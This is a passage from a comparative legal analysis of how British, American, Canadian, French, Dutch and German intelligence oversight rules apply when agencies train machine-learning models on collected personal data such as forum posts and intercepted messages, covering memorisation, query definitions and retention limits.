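Some courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. The court concluded from the models' responses to simple requests for song lyrics that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the court compared this to an MP3 file, which also holds a simplified version of a work. The court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI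 copyright win in Germany* (2026) noted that the Suno judgment was not final and that the OpenAI case was before the appeal court.

The High Court in London seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy of the photo agency's pictures. But Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) points out that Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of its pictures, and that the judge accepted that memorisation can happen. An agency therefore cannot cite the case as authority that parameters never contain training data. Also, unlike copyright, which protects creative works, data protection can apply to a phone number on its own.

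The same file may also be personal data for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court focused on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the people in it. The UK's Information Commissioner has relied on that judgment before the Court of Appeal, according to Mondaq's *It's nothing personal*. A foreign partner that received only the forum model might be unable to link anything in it to a person, while the British agency could easily do so using its other records.

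### Section 199 applied to a model

Even if the model contains personal data, it may not be a bulk personal dataset. The definition in section 199 has several parts, and Parliament wrote them for files of records.

**"Obtains".** The agency obtained the posts, though in ordinary language it made the model rather than obtaining it. If some of the posts survive in the model, the better question is whether the agency still retains part of what it obtained. Copying a dataset into a new format surely doesn't take it outside the Act.

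A model's two billion numbers are "a set of information", even if no one can read them and most of the training data has been lost. The Hamburg paper correctly contrasts models with encrypted files, because a key restores an encrypted file completely and nothing can restore a model's entire training data. However, this difference doesn't stop the information that remains from being a set.

Whether the model holds **"personal data relating to a number of individuals"** depends on how many people's data tests can recover from it. The Act does not define "a number". If tests recover three people's phone numbers, the agency could fairly argue that a law about bulk data is meant to cover larger groups. That argument fails if they recover the numbers of 4,000 people, about one for every 10,000 posts.

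**The majority are not of intelligence interest.** This condition is easy to meet because the model is likely to retain data about people whose posts were unusual or repeated, and neither has much to do with being a suspect.

The agency's best defence is probably that the model is not "held electronically for analysis". It keeps the forum posts to analyse them, but it keeps the model to analyse other things, such as seized laptops. The wording doesn't expressly require analysis of the set itself, so an overseer could argue that any analytical use is enough. The agency's reading seems more natural, unless staff can also question the model about people on the forum.

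On this reading, the firearms detector is very unlikely to be a bulk personal dataset. A model that generates text probably is one if staff can query it and it can reproduce details about thousands of forum users. The search model probably isn't one if the agency deletes both the index of posts and the version of the model that fills in hidden words, and tests recover little from what remains.

A model that falls outside section 199 can still contain personal data under Part 4 of the Data Protection Act. Part 4 does not require that most of the people in the data be unlikely to interest the agency, or that the data be held for analysis. If the model does contain personal data, the agency would have to justify how long it keeps the model, unless the national security exemption applies. It would not need a warrant or a Judicial Commissioner's approval to keep it.

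### When processed data leaves the regime

The agency could also rely on paragraph 2.8 of *Bulk personal datasets*, which lets a new dataset leave the regime once staff have deleted the records of enough people of no interest. Staff can then use the smaller, targeted dataset in investigations even if they delete the original. The agency might argue that training does the same thing more thoroughly, because it turns 40 million posts into a set of parameters. On this view, the origin of the parameters shouldn't matter if they don't meet the definition.

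The general principle is sound. The Act regulates datasets, and it would be strange to regulate a translation model forever because its training data once needed a warrant. The EDPB similarly accepts under the GDPR that even unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the organisation has made the model truly anonymous and using it involves no personal data.

But paragraph 2.8 is weak authority for applying that principle to a trained model. It applies to the initial examination, which does not extend to building a general tool. In the code's example, the agency can also check its work by reading the remaining records and counting how many concern people of potential interest, but nobody can read a model's parameters this way. The targeted dataset leaves the regime because most of the people still in it may matter to an investigation. A model would have to leave because it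 retains too little information about anyone, and the agency needs different evidence to show that.

It would be sensible to make the agency provide this evidence. Until it does, the overseer should treat the model as covered by the authorisation for the posts, with the same expiry date and limits on use. Otherwise the agency could gain the right to keep a model indefinitely by never testing it.

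The most informative extraction tests check what the model has memorised by comparing its output with the original posts. If the agency deletes the posts promptly, as it should, it can no longer run these tests. The authorisation should therefore require the agency to test the model before deleting the posts. If the results were good enough, the agency could keep the model without yearly renewals. Otherwise, it would have to retrain the model, seek authority to keep it, or delete it along with the posts.

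## How the United States and Canada authorise training

The main surveillance laws in the United States and Canada, like Britain's, have detailed rules for searching people's data but none written for training a model on it. An American agency or Canada's domestic intelligence service could probably copy the forum's public pages and train on them without asking a court. But if the forum were less public and most of its users were Canadian, the Canadian service would need a Federal Court judge's permission to keep the posts.

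### Section 702 and its procedures

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the American power with the most published rules. Agencies use it to make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It wouldn't cover the forum posts, which anyone can copy from a website. But an agency might want to train the same kind of search model on messages obtained under Section 702, or search those messages with a model trained on the forum posts.

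No judge approves the individual targets. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to approve what they call certifications. As ODNI, the director's office, explains, these specify the categories of intelligence that the agencies may collect for up to a year. Three sets of procedures come with them:

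- Targeting procedures restrict collection to foreigners whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad.
- Minimisation procedures limit what the agency may keep and share about "US persons", who are mainly citizens and permanent residents.
- Querying procedures control how staff search the messages.

The court checks all three against FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a judge approved that year's procedures after hearing from two outside lawyers. A month earlier, the same judge had faulted the procedures for a new drug-trafficking certification, partly because its targets were so varied that it was "virtually guaranteed" to bring in many irrelevant messages. That reasoning would be useful in a case about training, because a model learns from the irrelevant messages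 too.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) repeats the board's earlier view that Section 702 collection is not "bulk", because the agencies choose each target individually. This fairly describes how the messages arrive, but there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If each target exchanged messages with 50 other people, the agencies would hold messages from up to 17 million people who were not targets, and a training run could use all of those messages.

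### Whether training is a query

FISA defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve stored communications of or about US persons that the agency has not yet minimised. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses a slightly wider definition that covers anyone's messages in *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024). Its public leaflet *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* compares a query to finding an email in an inbox.

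A training run doesn't fit either definition, because the engineer enters no search term and the software retrieves no particular message for her. The main rules on queries therefore don't apply to her. Under those rules, a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence and must avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. NSA's lawyers must also approve any term that identifies a US person before staff use it to search the content of messages. An engineer who searched for Arabic messages about weapons to build a training set would have to consider these rules, but one who copied the whole database probably wouldn't.

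NSA's definition of a query also excludes "processing", which includes any automatic step designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the messages. Building a search index clearly counts as processing. Training fits the definition less well, because its purpose is to change a model rather than to organise the messages it learns from, though NSA could reply that the model's purpose is to organise messages.

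An activity stops being processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, as it would when the engineer's colleagues read messages to label them. It also stops being processing if software, with no person looking, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigations, intelligence analysis or prevention. A model that automatically added names to a watchlist would do this, but the calculations in a training run probably would not. Still, this second limit is an improvement on the British definition of examination, which has no equivalent.

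### The exception for building systems

NSA has a more direct argument for training. The *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) do not restrict "activities necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that process or store Section 702 information. Under a matching exception in the querying procedures, an engineer who needs to run searches to build or test such a system does not have to be looking for foreign intelligence or get a lawyer's approval first, though NSA must still record any US-person search term, the date and who used it.

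Neither exception mentions machine learning, and "training" in the same passages refers to training staff. But a search model that will run on Section 702 messages is plausibly a system that processes them. That argument is weaker for a model that is trained on those messages and then used only on seized laptops. NSA could claim that such a model stores Section 702 information because it has memorised some of the messages, but this would be an awkward admission for the agency.

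The work must also be "necessary", so an overseer can ask why public text would not do. Staff who rely on the minimisation exception must depart from the other rules as little as practicable, which matters most for retention. NSA normally has to destroy the messages within five years of the certification's expiry, unless it decides that a particular item is worth keeping. The procedures set a one-year limit for information kept for security assessments but none for information used to build systems. The duty to depart from the rules as little as practicable suggests that NSA may not keep a training set indefinitely, and it would be strange if a message that NSA had to destroy could remain in a model. However, NSA could read the lack of a limit as permission to keep the set.

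The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has a narrower exception than NSA. Its staff may normally review raw messages only to decide whether they contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) lift that restriction for work needed to create or test FBI systems, but the retention rules still apply. The FBI also has much less data to train on than NSA, since in 2025 it received raw data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets.

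Congress set stricter rules where it addressed testing directly. Another part of FISA lets agencies test surveillance equipment on real communications without a court order, but they may use the contents only to assess the equipment and must destroy them when the test ends. That rule doesn't govern Section 702 data, but it is some evidence that Congress did not regard people's communications as ordinary material for engineering work.

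The court has considered at least one new tool, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) capability for processing Section 702 information more efficiently "in a manner that does not involve a query". It accepted the capability in an April 2024 opinion, but ODNI's summary of the opinion does not identify the technology. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, infers that a change in the Section 702 procedures probably concerned AI. It proposes a legal test based on whether a person can observe the information. The test is simple to apply and would cover the labelling, but if a model memorised messages, the test would not apply until someone prompted the model to reproduce one.

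### A secret ruling on filters

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the certifications for another year but objected to some of the tools agencies use to filter search results. Both agencies' procedures allow staff to sort the results of a query without making a new one. The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) give sorting by date as an example. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports, citing the New York Times, that the judge found that narrowing the results to one American's messages effectively turns a search for a foreign target into a query about a US person.

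An earlier FBI tool of this kind, the "Advanced Filter Function", let staff pick a case file from a menu and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department found that choosing one of those people ran a new query on raw data, and that the government lacked the records to check whether these queries had followed the rules. The FBI then switched the tool off.

A search model could raise the same problem without a menu. Suppose an analyst searches for a foreign arms dealer's messages and then asks the model for anything about "his cousin in Ohio". The analyst hasn't typed a name, but the model might put one American woman's emails at the top of the results. Under the reported reasoning, that could well count as a query about a US person. Engineers would need to know this before building the model, because the agency would have to log which people the model's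 rankings single out as well as what analysts type.

The American Prospect (2026), citing the Times, reported that agencies had to "re-engineer" the tools. The Justice Department appealed the ruling, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, published by Senator Wyden's office, includes a letter in which two senior senators asked for the opinion's release within 15 days. According to The American Prospect, significant opinions must by law be published within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 13 September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center requested the opinion in October, received no response, and sued to obtain it on 24 November. Almost no one outside government can therefore read the court's most recent thinking on automated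 tools.

A separate dispute is whether officials need a warrant to search the messages for a particular American. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a terrorism case, now under appeal, in which a district court treated such a search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment that presumptively needs a warrant. The objection to these searches is that officials look for a particular American without a judge's approval. Training has no such target, which weakens any argument by analogy that it is also a separate use of the messages. For the same reason, the warrant requirement that Congress has been debating would probably not cover training.

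### Data collected abroad or bought

Much American foreign intelligence collection falls outside FISA, including a great deal of interception overseas. It is governed by Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. Each agency follows procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and no court reviews them in advance. The order allows agencies to collect publicly available information about US persons, so it would be the natural authority for copying the forum.

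For signals intelligence, a 2022 executive order adds requirements of necessity and proportionality and limits the use of bulk data to six purposes, such as countering terrorism. These safeguards may not cover model training, because the order kept the scope of a 2014 directive that excluded activities undertaken to test or develop signals intelligence capabilities, and training a search model could count as developing one. If the safeguards do apply, an engineer who wanted to train on bulk intercepts would have to connect her model to one of the six purposes. An overseer could argue that the exclusion was meant for trials of collection equipment, and that building a lasting product from millions of stored messages is a different activity. The wording supports either view, so the overseer should at least ask whether the agency has relied on the exclusion.

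Agencies can also buy data. A broker might sell the 40 million posts with the locations of the phones used to write them. An agency can often buy records without a warrant even when it would need one to demand them from a company. Opponents call this a loophole, and in April 2026 about 50 House Democrats asked for it to be closed. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using large language models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

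ODNI issued a policy framework for commercially available data in May 2024. It calls for extra safeguards when the data is sensitive, such as recording why the agency needs it and controlling who has access. A careful agency could adapt these to a training project fairly easily. But the framework is executive policy, so officials can change it without asking Congress or a court.

### American oversight in late 2026

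Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported. It then extended it to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Congress did not extend it again, and the authority lapsed.

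Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire and the court keeps its power to supervise them. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, without new legislation, the government would generally need a court order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

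In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before the new Congress took office. In early December it was still unclear whether the annual defence bill would include the renewal.

Even if Congress does nothing, agencies will have many messages to train on. If the unpublished 2026 procedures keep the five-year limit, NSA could hold messages from the current certification until March 2032, and a model trained on them might stay in use longer. Any law that renews or replaces Section 702 should therefore cover the stored messages as well as new collection.

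The status of the government's AI policy is less certain. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and an accompanying framework banned certain uses and required agencies to assess the risks of others. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review the policies made under that order. He did not expressly cancel the memorandum, but an overseer can't assume that its safeguards still apply. The overseer should ask the agency which AI policy it was following when the training run began.

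The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is also much weaker than it was. It reviews and advises on counter-terrorism programmes but doesn't authorise them. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left the five-seat board without a quorum. Its April 2026 report on Section 702 lists one member, Beth Williams, and presents the analysis as the staff's own because no board with a quorum had voted on it.

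The staff found that FBI queries about US persons fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and that each one now receives three reviews. This is progress on the problem Congress set out to fix in 2024. But the measure counts only queries, so an agency could train a model on every message in its database without increasing the count.

### Canada's rules for datasets

Canada's law came from a dispute over keeping data. In 2016 the Federal Court ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats to national security, had illegally retained information about people who posed no threat. CSIS had warrants to intercept suspects' communications, and since 2006 it had stored details of who contacted whom to analyse by computer. Justice Simon Noël held that CSIS could keep only what was strictly necessary for its investigations. He also found that it had breached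 its duty to be candid with the court by not explaining the programme.

Parliament responded by adding a dataset regime to the CSIS Act, which took effect in 2019. It covers electronic collections of personal information that do not directly and immediately relate to a threat, so it is close in purpose to the British rules on bulk personal datasets. The approval that CSIS needs depends on the type of dataset:

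| Dataset | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Publicly available | CSIS itself, if the dataset is relevant to its work |
| Mainly about Canadians or people in Canada | The minister and the Intelligence Commissioner approve the class before collection, and a Federal Court judge must authorise CSIS to keep the dataset |
| Mainly about foreigners abroad | The minister or a designated official authorises CSIS to keep the dataset, and the Intelligence Commissioner must approve |

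The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews whether such decisions are reasonable, much as a Judicial Commissioner does in Britain. Noël took the post in 2022. Since amendments in 2024, CSIS has had 180 days to evaluate a new dataset, and may not query or exploit the data during that time. A Federal Court judge can then authorise CSIS to keep a Canadian dataset for up to five years, whereas British authorisations last one year.

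The Act defines two ways to use a dataset. A query is "a specific search, with respect to a person or entity", to obtain intelligence. Exploitation is "a computational analysis of one or more datasets" to obtain intelligence "that would not otherwise be apparent". CSIS may query or exploit Canadian and foreign datasets for its investigations only to the extent strictly necessary.

Training is not a query, since the engineer isn't searching for anyone. It is a computational analysis, so whether it counts as exploitation depends on its purpose. Her immediate aim is to build a tool, and she might finish it without obtaining any intelligence from the posts, but CSIS would build the tool only to find intelligence that analysts would otherwise miss. The narrow reading, under which training is not exploitation, follows the wording more closely, because the definition seems to concern intelligence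 drawn from the dataset itself, and CSIS would use the forum model on other documents.

CSIS might not benefit from successfully arguing that training is neither a query nor exploitation, because it would then need some other authority to train. The 2016 ruling makes it hard to argue that CSIS may use bystanders' data in any way the Act does not prohibit, since the court rejected a similar assumption about keeping that data. CSIS could rely on its general power to investigate threats, but that power has its own strict necessity test, which a general search model might not pass.

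Treating training as exploitation would be more workable, even if it stretches the statute's wording. CSIS would then clearly have the power to train, and for a Canadian or foreign dataset it would have to show why it needed these posts. The rules on keeping the results of exploitation might also apply to the finished model, in which case CSIS would need a separate justification for keeping the model. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding the development of analytical tools to the definition of exploitation.

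### What Canada's review agency has found

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews this work afterwards. By law, CSIS must give it information about seven categories of activity, according to NSIRA's *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024*. If NSIRA thinks CSIS may have queried or exploited a dataset unlawfully, it can start a process that puts the matter before the Federal Court.

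In its review of the CSIS dataset regime, listed in *Completed Reviews*, NSIRA found that CSIS was applying the regime in ways inconsistent with the Act and had not fully informed the Federal Court about how it interpreted the law. CSIS was also collecting some datasets under its general power to investigate threats. NSIRA warned that this could create a parallel way to collect datasets, with weaker thresholds and none of the outside approval that Parliament had intended. CSIS could use the same power for a training project if it described the whole forum as threat-related because some of its users discussed weapons.

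Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), works under a separate statute, which generally forbids it to direct its activities at Canadians but still lets it use publicly available information and test software and systems. Information does not count as "publicly available" if a Canadian has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. This limit is a better safeguard than the CSIS Act offers, because that Act does not define the phrase.

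In a review of one CSE programme, NSIRA found that the agency had not fully explained its testing and evaluation to the minister or made clear how far it was involved in operations. One of NSIRA's 11 recommendations was to make applications for ministerial authorisations complete and transparent. An agency can easily describe building a model as testing, so an overseer should ask when a trial becomes operational use and who decides. In early 2026 NSIRA began a review of how Canada's security and intelligence bodies use and govern AI.

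### The forum project in each country

The US and Canadian systems lead to similar results for the large public forum but different results for the small forum, which only account holders can read. In this comparison, most of the small forum's users live in the country whose agency wants the posts.

| Training data | United States | Canada (CSIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Large public forum | No court; the agency follows its own procedures under Executive Order 12333 | No judge; CSIS decides that the posts are publicly available and relevant |
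| Small forum that requires an account | Probably no court, though internal rules may limit how staff get access | An approved class, then a Federal Court judge's authorisation to keep the posts |
| The small forum's posts, bought from a broker | Generally no warrant; executive policy on commercial data | The same approvals, unless CSIS treats anything on sale as publicly available |
| Intercepted messages | For Section 702 data, court-approved procedures with an exception for building systems | The terms of the warrant and the limits from the 2016 ruling |

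The United States and Canada require less outside approval for the large forum than Britain does, where a Judicial Commissioner would have to approve either the dataset or a category that included it. The difference matters most if the engineer wants to identify anonymous writers, because neither the American nor the Canadian rules on public data would require her to show a judge what the model is for.

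For the small forum, the Canadian judge decides whether CSIS may keep the posts and could ask what it plans to build with them. A candid application should describe the model, given what the court said in 2016 about information CSIS had withheld. In the United States, the agency's lawyers, its inspector general or a congressional committee might ask the same questions, but the engineer could finish training without any judge learning of the project.

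## How France, the Netherlands and Germany authorise training

France has had a statutory rule since 2021 for using collected intelligence to develop surveillance tools. The Dutch services exempted similar work from their ordinary rules on bulk data, and in June 2026 their watchdog found they had no legal basis for this. Germany's constitutional court has not ruled on training, but its judgments on surveillance and data analysis suggest that parliament would have to set the main limits itself.

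### The French research provision

French intelligence services normally have to destroy raw material quickly. Under article L. 822-2 of the internal security code, they can keep intercepted messages for 30 days, recordings of private conversations for 120 days, and data about who contacted whom for four years. An engineer training a search model on intercepted messages might have to delete the first batch before she had finished cleaning it.

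Parliament added an exception in July 2021. According to the text in the Journal officiel (2021), the official gazette, the services may keep this material longer if they use it only to research and develop technical means of collecting or exploiting intelligence. Several conditions apply:

- The services may not use the material to monitor the people concerned.
- Only specially authorised staff who work exclusively on this research may have access, and only on the services' premises. Authorised staff from one defence ministry unit may also have access.
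- The material must no longer show why a service collected it, and staff must not be able to use it to look for anyone's identity.
- The services may keep only what the research strictly requires. They must destroy it once they no longer need it to validate the tool, and at the latest five years after collecting it.

The provision does not mention machine learning, but a model that searches messages is plainly a technical means of exploiting intelligence. The provision raises the maximum retention period for intercepted messages from 30 days to five years. The five years run from the date of collection, so a project that starts with three-year-old messages can use them for only two more years, including for retraining.

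The rule on staff keeps analysts away from the engineers' copy, and it also prevents engineers from working on the model and an investigation during the same period. The rule on identity is harder to apply to text, because people name themselves and each other in messages. A service could replace the names, or leave them in and block searches for them. The second method would expose more people if the model memorised their messages, so an overseer should ask which method the service uses.

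### Who approves a French research programme

The French prime minister must authorise the technical parameters of each research programme, and any substantial change to them, after receiving an opinion from the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees surveillance techniques. Approving a programme is closer to approving a training run than anything in the British system, where the authorisation is for a dataset.

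The prime minister approves only the parameters that ensure the programme meets the conditions on access, identity and retention. Suppose an engineer began with a translation model and then built one that recognises anonymous writers. She could use the same messages, on the same locked system, with the same deletion date. Arguably, no parameter would have changed, even though the second model is much more threatening. The CNCTR could reduce this risk by asking for the model's purpose in every application.

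The CNCTR can inspect the research material and can recommend at any time that the prime minister suspend or end a programme, but it cannot stop one itself. The same 2021 law strengthened its position on ordinary surveillance by sending a case immediately to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, if the prime minister authorises a technique against the CNCTR's advice. The research provision does not include that safeguard, although the CNCTR may be able to bring a case under its general powers.

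The provision also leaves some uses of data unregulated. It covers only material kept beyond the ordinary time limits, so it leaves open whether an engineer may train on messages during their first 30 days, and whether the conditions would apply if she did. It would not cover the forum posts, because copying public web pages is not one of the surveillance techniques whose results article L. 822-2 governs. It also does not require the government to publish the number of programmes, so the public cannot learn from it how many models the services have built.

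The provision's largest omission concerns the finished model. The services must destroy the messages within five years, but they are expected to keep the model trained on them. If the model has memorised some of the messages, that content will outlast the limit, so the CNCTR would have a good argument for requiring a test for memorisation before the messages are destroyed.

Still, French legislators addressed this research openly. In the committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a speaker proposed keeping the Senate's improvements to the article that allowed it. Britain, by contrast, addressed capability development only in a code of practice.

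### Dutch approval and supervision

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Before either can use the most intrusive powers, such as hacking and telephone tapping, the minister must give permission and the TIB, a small review board, must find that permission lawful. The CTIVD supervises what the services do afterwards, including how they use and delete data.

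Whether the TIB sees a training project depends mostly on how the service obtained the data. The services may collect public information, buy datasets or accept them from foreign partners under a general power that does not involve the TIB. An engineer could therefore copy the large public forum without the TIB's approval. Copying the small forum, where readers need an account, might require an undercover officer to register, which could count as using a special power with stricter conditions.

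Before staff can use any bulk dataset, the service must assess how far the dataset intrudes on privacy, and the minister must place it under one of three access regimes. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), an inspection report on bulk datasets, describes these regimes. Under the standard regime, staff may have access if their work requires it. Under the restricted regime, a team needs permission, which lasts up to a year. The strictest regime also limits the team to searching for approved details connected to its investigation, although the head of the service can give access to certain groups of specialists too.

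Time limits again depend on the source. A service must review a dataset from the general power after 36, 24 or 12 months, with the shortest period for the most sensitive data. It may use a dataset from a special power for 18 months, which the minister can then extend by a year at a time. A ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, confirms that the CTIVD's supervision of these extensions is binding. The CTIVD has not yet had to overrule an extension, but in one case it warned that it might, and the service withdrew its request and did not keep the data any longer.

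This arrangement gives weaker protection to the more sensitive data. CTIVD found that the services placed datasets obtained under the general power in the two stricter regimes more often than datasets obtained under special powers. It recommended basing the rules on how intrusive the data is. That would also make sense for training, because forum posts are just as private, and a model is just as likely to memorise them, whether the service bought them from a broker or hacked the forum.

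### Relevance and automated analysis

The Dutch duty to assess relevance is hard to reconcile with training. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, a service that uses a special power must examine the data as soon as possible, and within 18 months at most, to decide whether it is relevant to an investigation. It must destroy the rest. This suits an analyst, who can keep a suspect's posts and delete everyone else's, but an engineer training a model wants those other people's posts too.

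A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 ended the services' duty to assess the relevance of a bulk dataset's contents as soon as possible. Parliament did this because analysts mainly use such datasets to look things up and can't always predict which entry will matter, but the change would also let engineers keep a complete training set for longer.

Another general rule may limit the engineer more. The services may not process personal data because of someone's religion, race, health, trade union membership or sex life. They may process data about these subjects only in addition to other data, and only if it is unavoidable for their purpose. A model that searches for weapons deals hardly needs posts about cancer treatment, so she would have to remove as many as she reasonably could. CTIVD found no prohibited data in the sample it checked, but the datasets in its case study contained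 identifying details, which are much easier to screen than 40 million forum posts.

The 2017 Act also regulates automated analysis. The services may compare datasets and search them for patterns, but they may not act against a person solely because of the result. The heads of the services are responsible for the quality of their algorithms and models. Stricter rules apply to some analysis of data from bulk cable interception. These rules would matter once an analyst used the search model, but they do not settle whether an engineer may build it from bystanders' messages.

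### The finding on supporting work

The services had tried to settle that question themselves by distinguishing bulk datasets used directly for intelligence from those used to support their work. CTIVD gives improving models or applications as an example of support. The services did not apply the access regimes, data reduction or statutory time limits to the support datasets. Instead, they relied on a separation of duties that gave only a few staff access.

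CTIVD accepted the separation as a reasonable way to limit the intrusion, but found the practice unlawful because the law contains no exception for supporting work. The services had in effect created their own version of the French provision through internal policy, without the five-year limit or the prime minister's approval.

The ministers responsible, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), agreed that the policy lacked a legal basis. They defended it in their reply to parliament, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, writing that the datasets contained mainly technical information and very little personal data, and that the policy allowed only slight intrusions on privacy. They promised to address supporting work in a new law and offered to discuss with the CTIVD how to manage until then, but did not promise to stop immediately.

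If the ministers' description is accurate, the finding is less alarming than it sounds, and the policy would not have allowed the forum project, since 40 million posts about people's lives are not mainly technical data. But the services decided for themselves which intrusions were slight. Because they did not assign these datasets to access regimes, the CTIVD did not receive the notifications it normally uses to check such decisions.

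*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, draws the stronger conclusion that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data and are not allowed to. The phrase "improving models" could plausibly mean this, but it could also cover simpler statistical models, and the CTIVD did not describe any machine-learning project. The legal objection would be the same for either kind of model.

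In its case study, the CTIVD also looked for improper algorithms and found no sign of them. This is only weak reassurance about training, because staff in those cases were looking up particular details in the datasets.

### Leaked data and combined datasets

Two other disputes in the same exchange matter for any agency that collects training data. The first is about what counts as public. Dutch services sometimes classified stolen data as publicly accessible because someone had offered it on the internet, perhaps only briefly and for money. They also classified some datasets as publicly accessible when they could not establish where the data came from. Public availability can help a dataset qualify for lighter access rules.

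The CTIVD did not find this unlawful, but pointed out that availability is a poor guide to the intrusion when the people concerned never published the data. Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius agreed that the services should treat data of uncertain origin as not public, but maintained that leaked or purchased data can still count as public. They added that, in practice, the sensitivity of the data matters more when choosing the regime. The CTIVD has the better argument for training, because a model could memorise a stolen medical record just as easily if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

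The second dispute is about when to assess several datasets together. The CTIVD wanted a framework for deciding this, because staff can combine what they find in different datasets. The ministers refused, arguing that almost every dataset might then fall under a stricter regime, including those that intrude very little on privacy. Their objection is reasonable for routine searches, since an analyst who looks up one phone number in two directories has not merged the directories.

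Suppose the engineer adds a leaked customer list to the forum posts and trains a model on both. The list links names to email addresses that resemble people's usernames, so the model could learn connections that neither dataset contains. Reviewing the datasets separately would miss this. The Dutch services could keep their current approach for searches and still assess all of a model's training data together.

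### The Dutch draft law

On 28 August 2026 the Dutch government opened a public consultation on a replacement for the 2017 Act. Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026) describes the replacement as a "threat-oriented" law that would let the services recognise threats faster and better. The temporary law expires on 1 July 2028, and the government wants the new law ready by then.

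Within two weeks, the watchdogs CTIVD (2026) and TIB jointly called the draft unbalanced because it extends powers and reduces safeguards. Their concerns include bulk data, AI and weaker oversight, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). In October, Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026) reported that privacy groups were warning of mass surveillance and AI experiments.

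Hubert (2026), a former member of the TIB, goes further in *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet*, arguing that the draft falls far short of what the European Court of Human Rights accepts and that changing a few articles would not fix it. The watchdogs have an institutional interest in keeping their powers, but they also know better than almost anyone outside the services how the present safeguards work.

CTIVD had suggested that the government consider a legal basis for supporting work if the services could show that they needed one, so including one would not in itself be a reason to oppose the draft. CTIVD wanted the law to specify which purposes count as support and to set safeguards that reflect the intrusion, possibly including the existing separation of duties. Members of the Dutch parliament could test the draft against that recommendation. A clause that allowed bulk data "to support the tasks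 of the services", with no list of purposes and no time limit, would legalise the current practice without correcting its faults.

### Germany's constitutional limits

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitutional right to private communications protects foreigners in other countries, which the government had denied. Journalists and a press freedom organisation had challenged the rules under which the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence agency, intercepted foreigners' communications abroad. The court found those rules unconstitutional but left them in force until the end of 2021 so that parliament could replace them.

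The judges accepted that large-scale interception without a specific suspect can be justified. They required defined purposes, limits on the volume of data, protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent oversight of the whole process. They also suggested that the law might have to regulate algorithms, particularly to ensure that overseers can understand in principle how they work. That standard would be hard to meet for a model with 2 billion parameters, because an agency could probably explain the model's training data, purpose and error rates, but not why it ranked one message above another.

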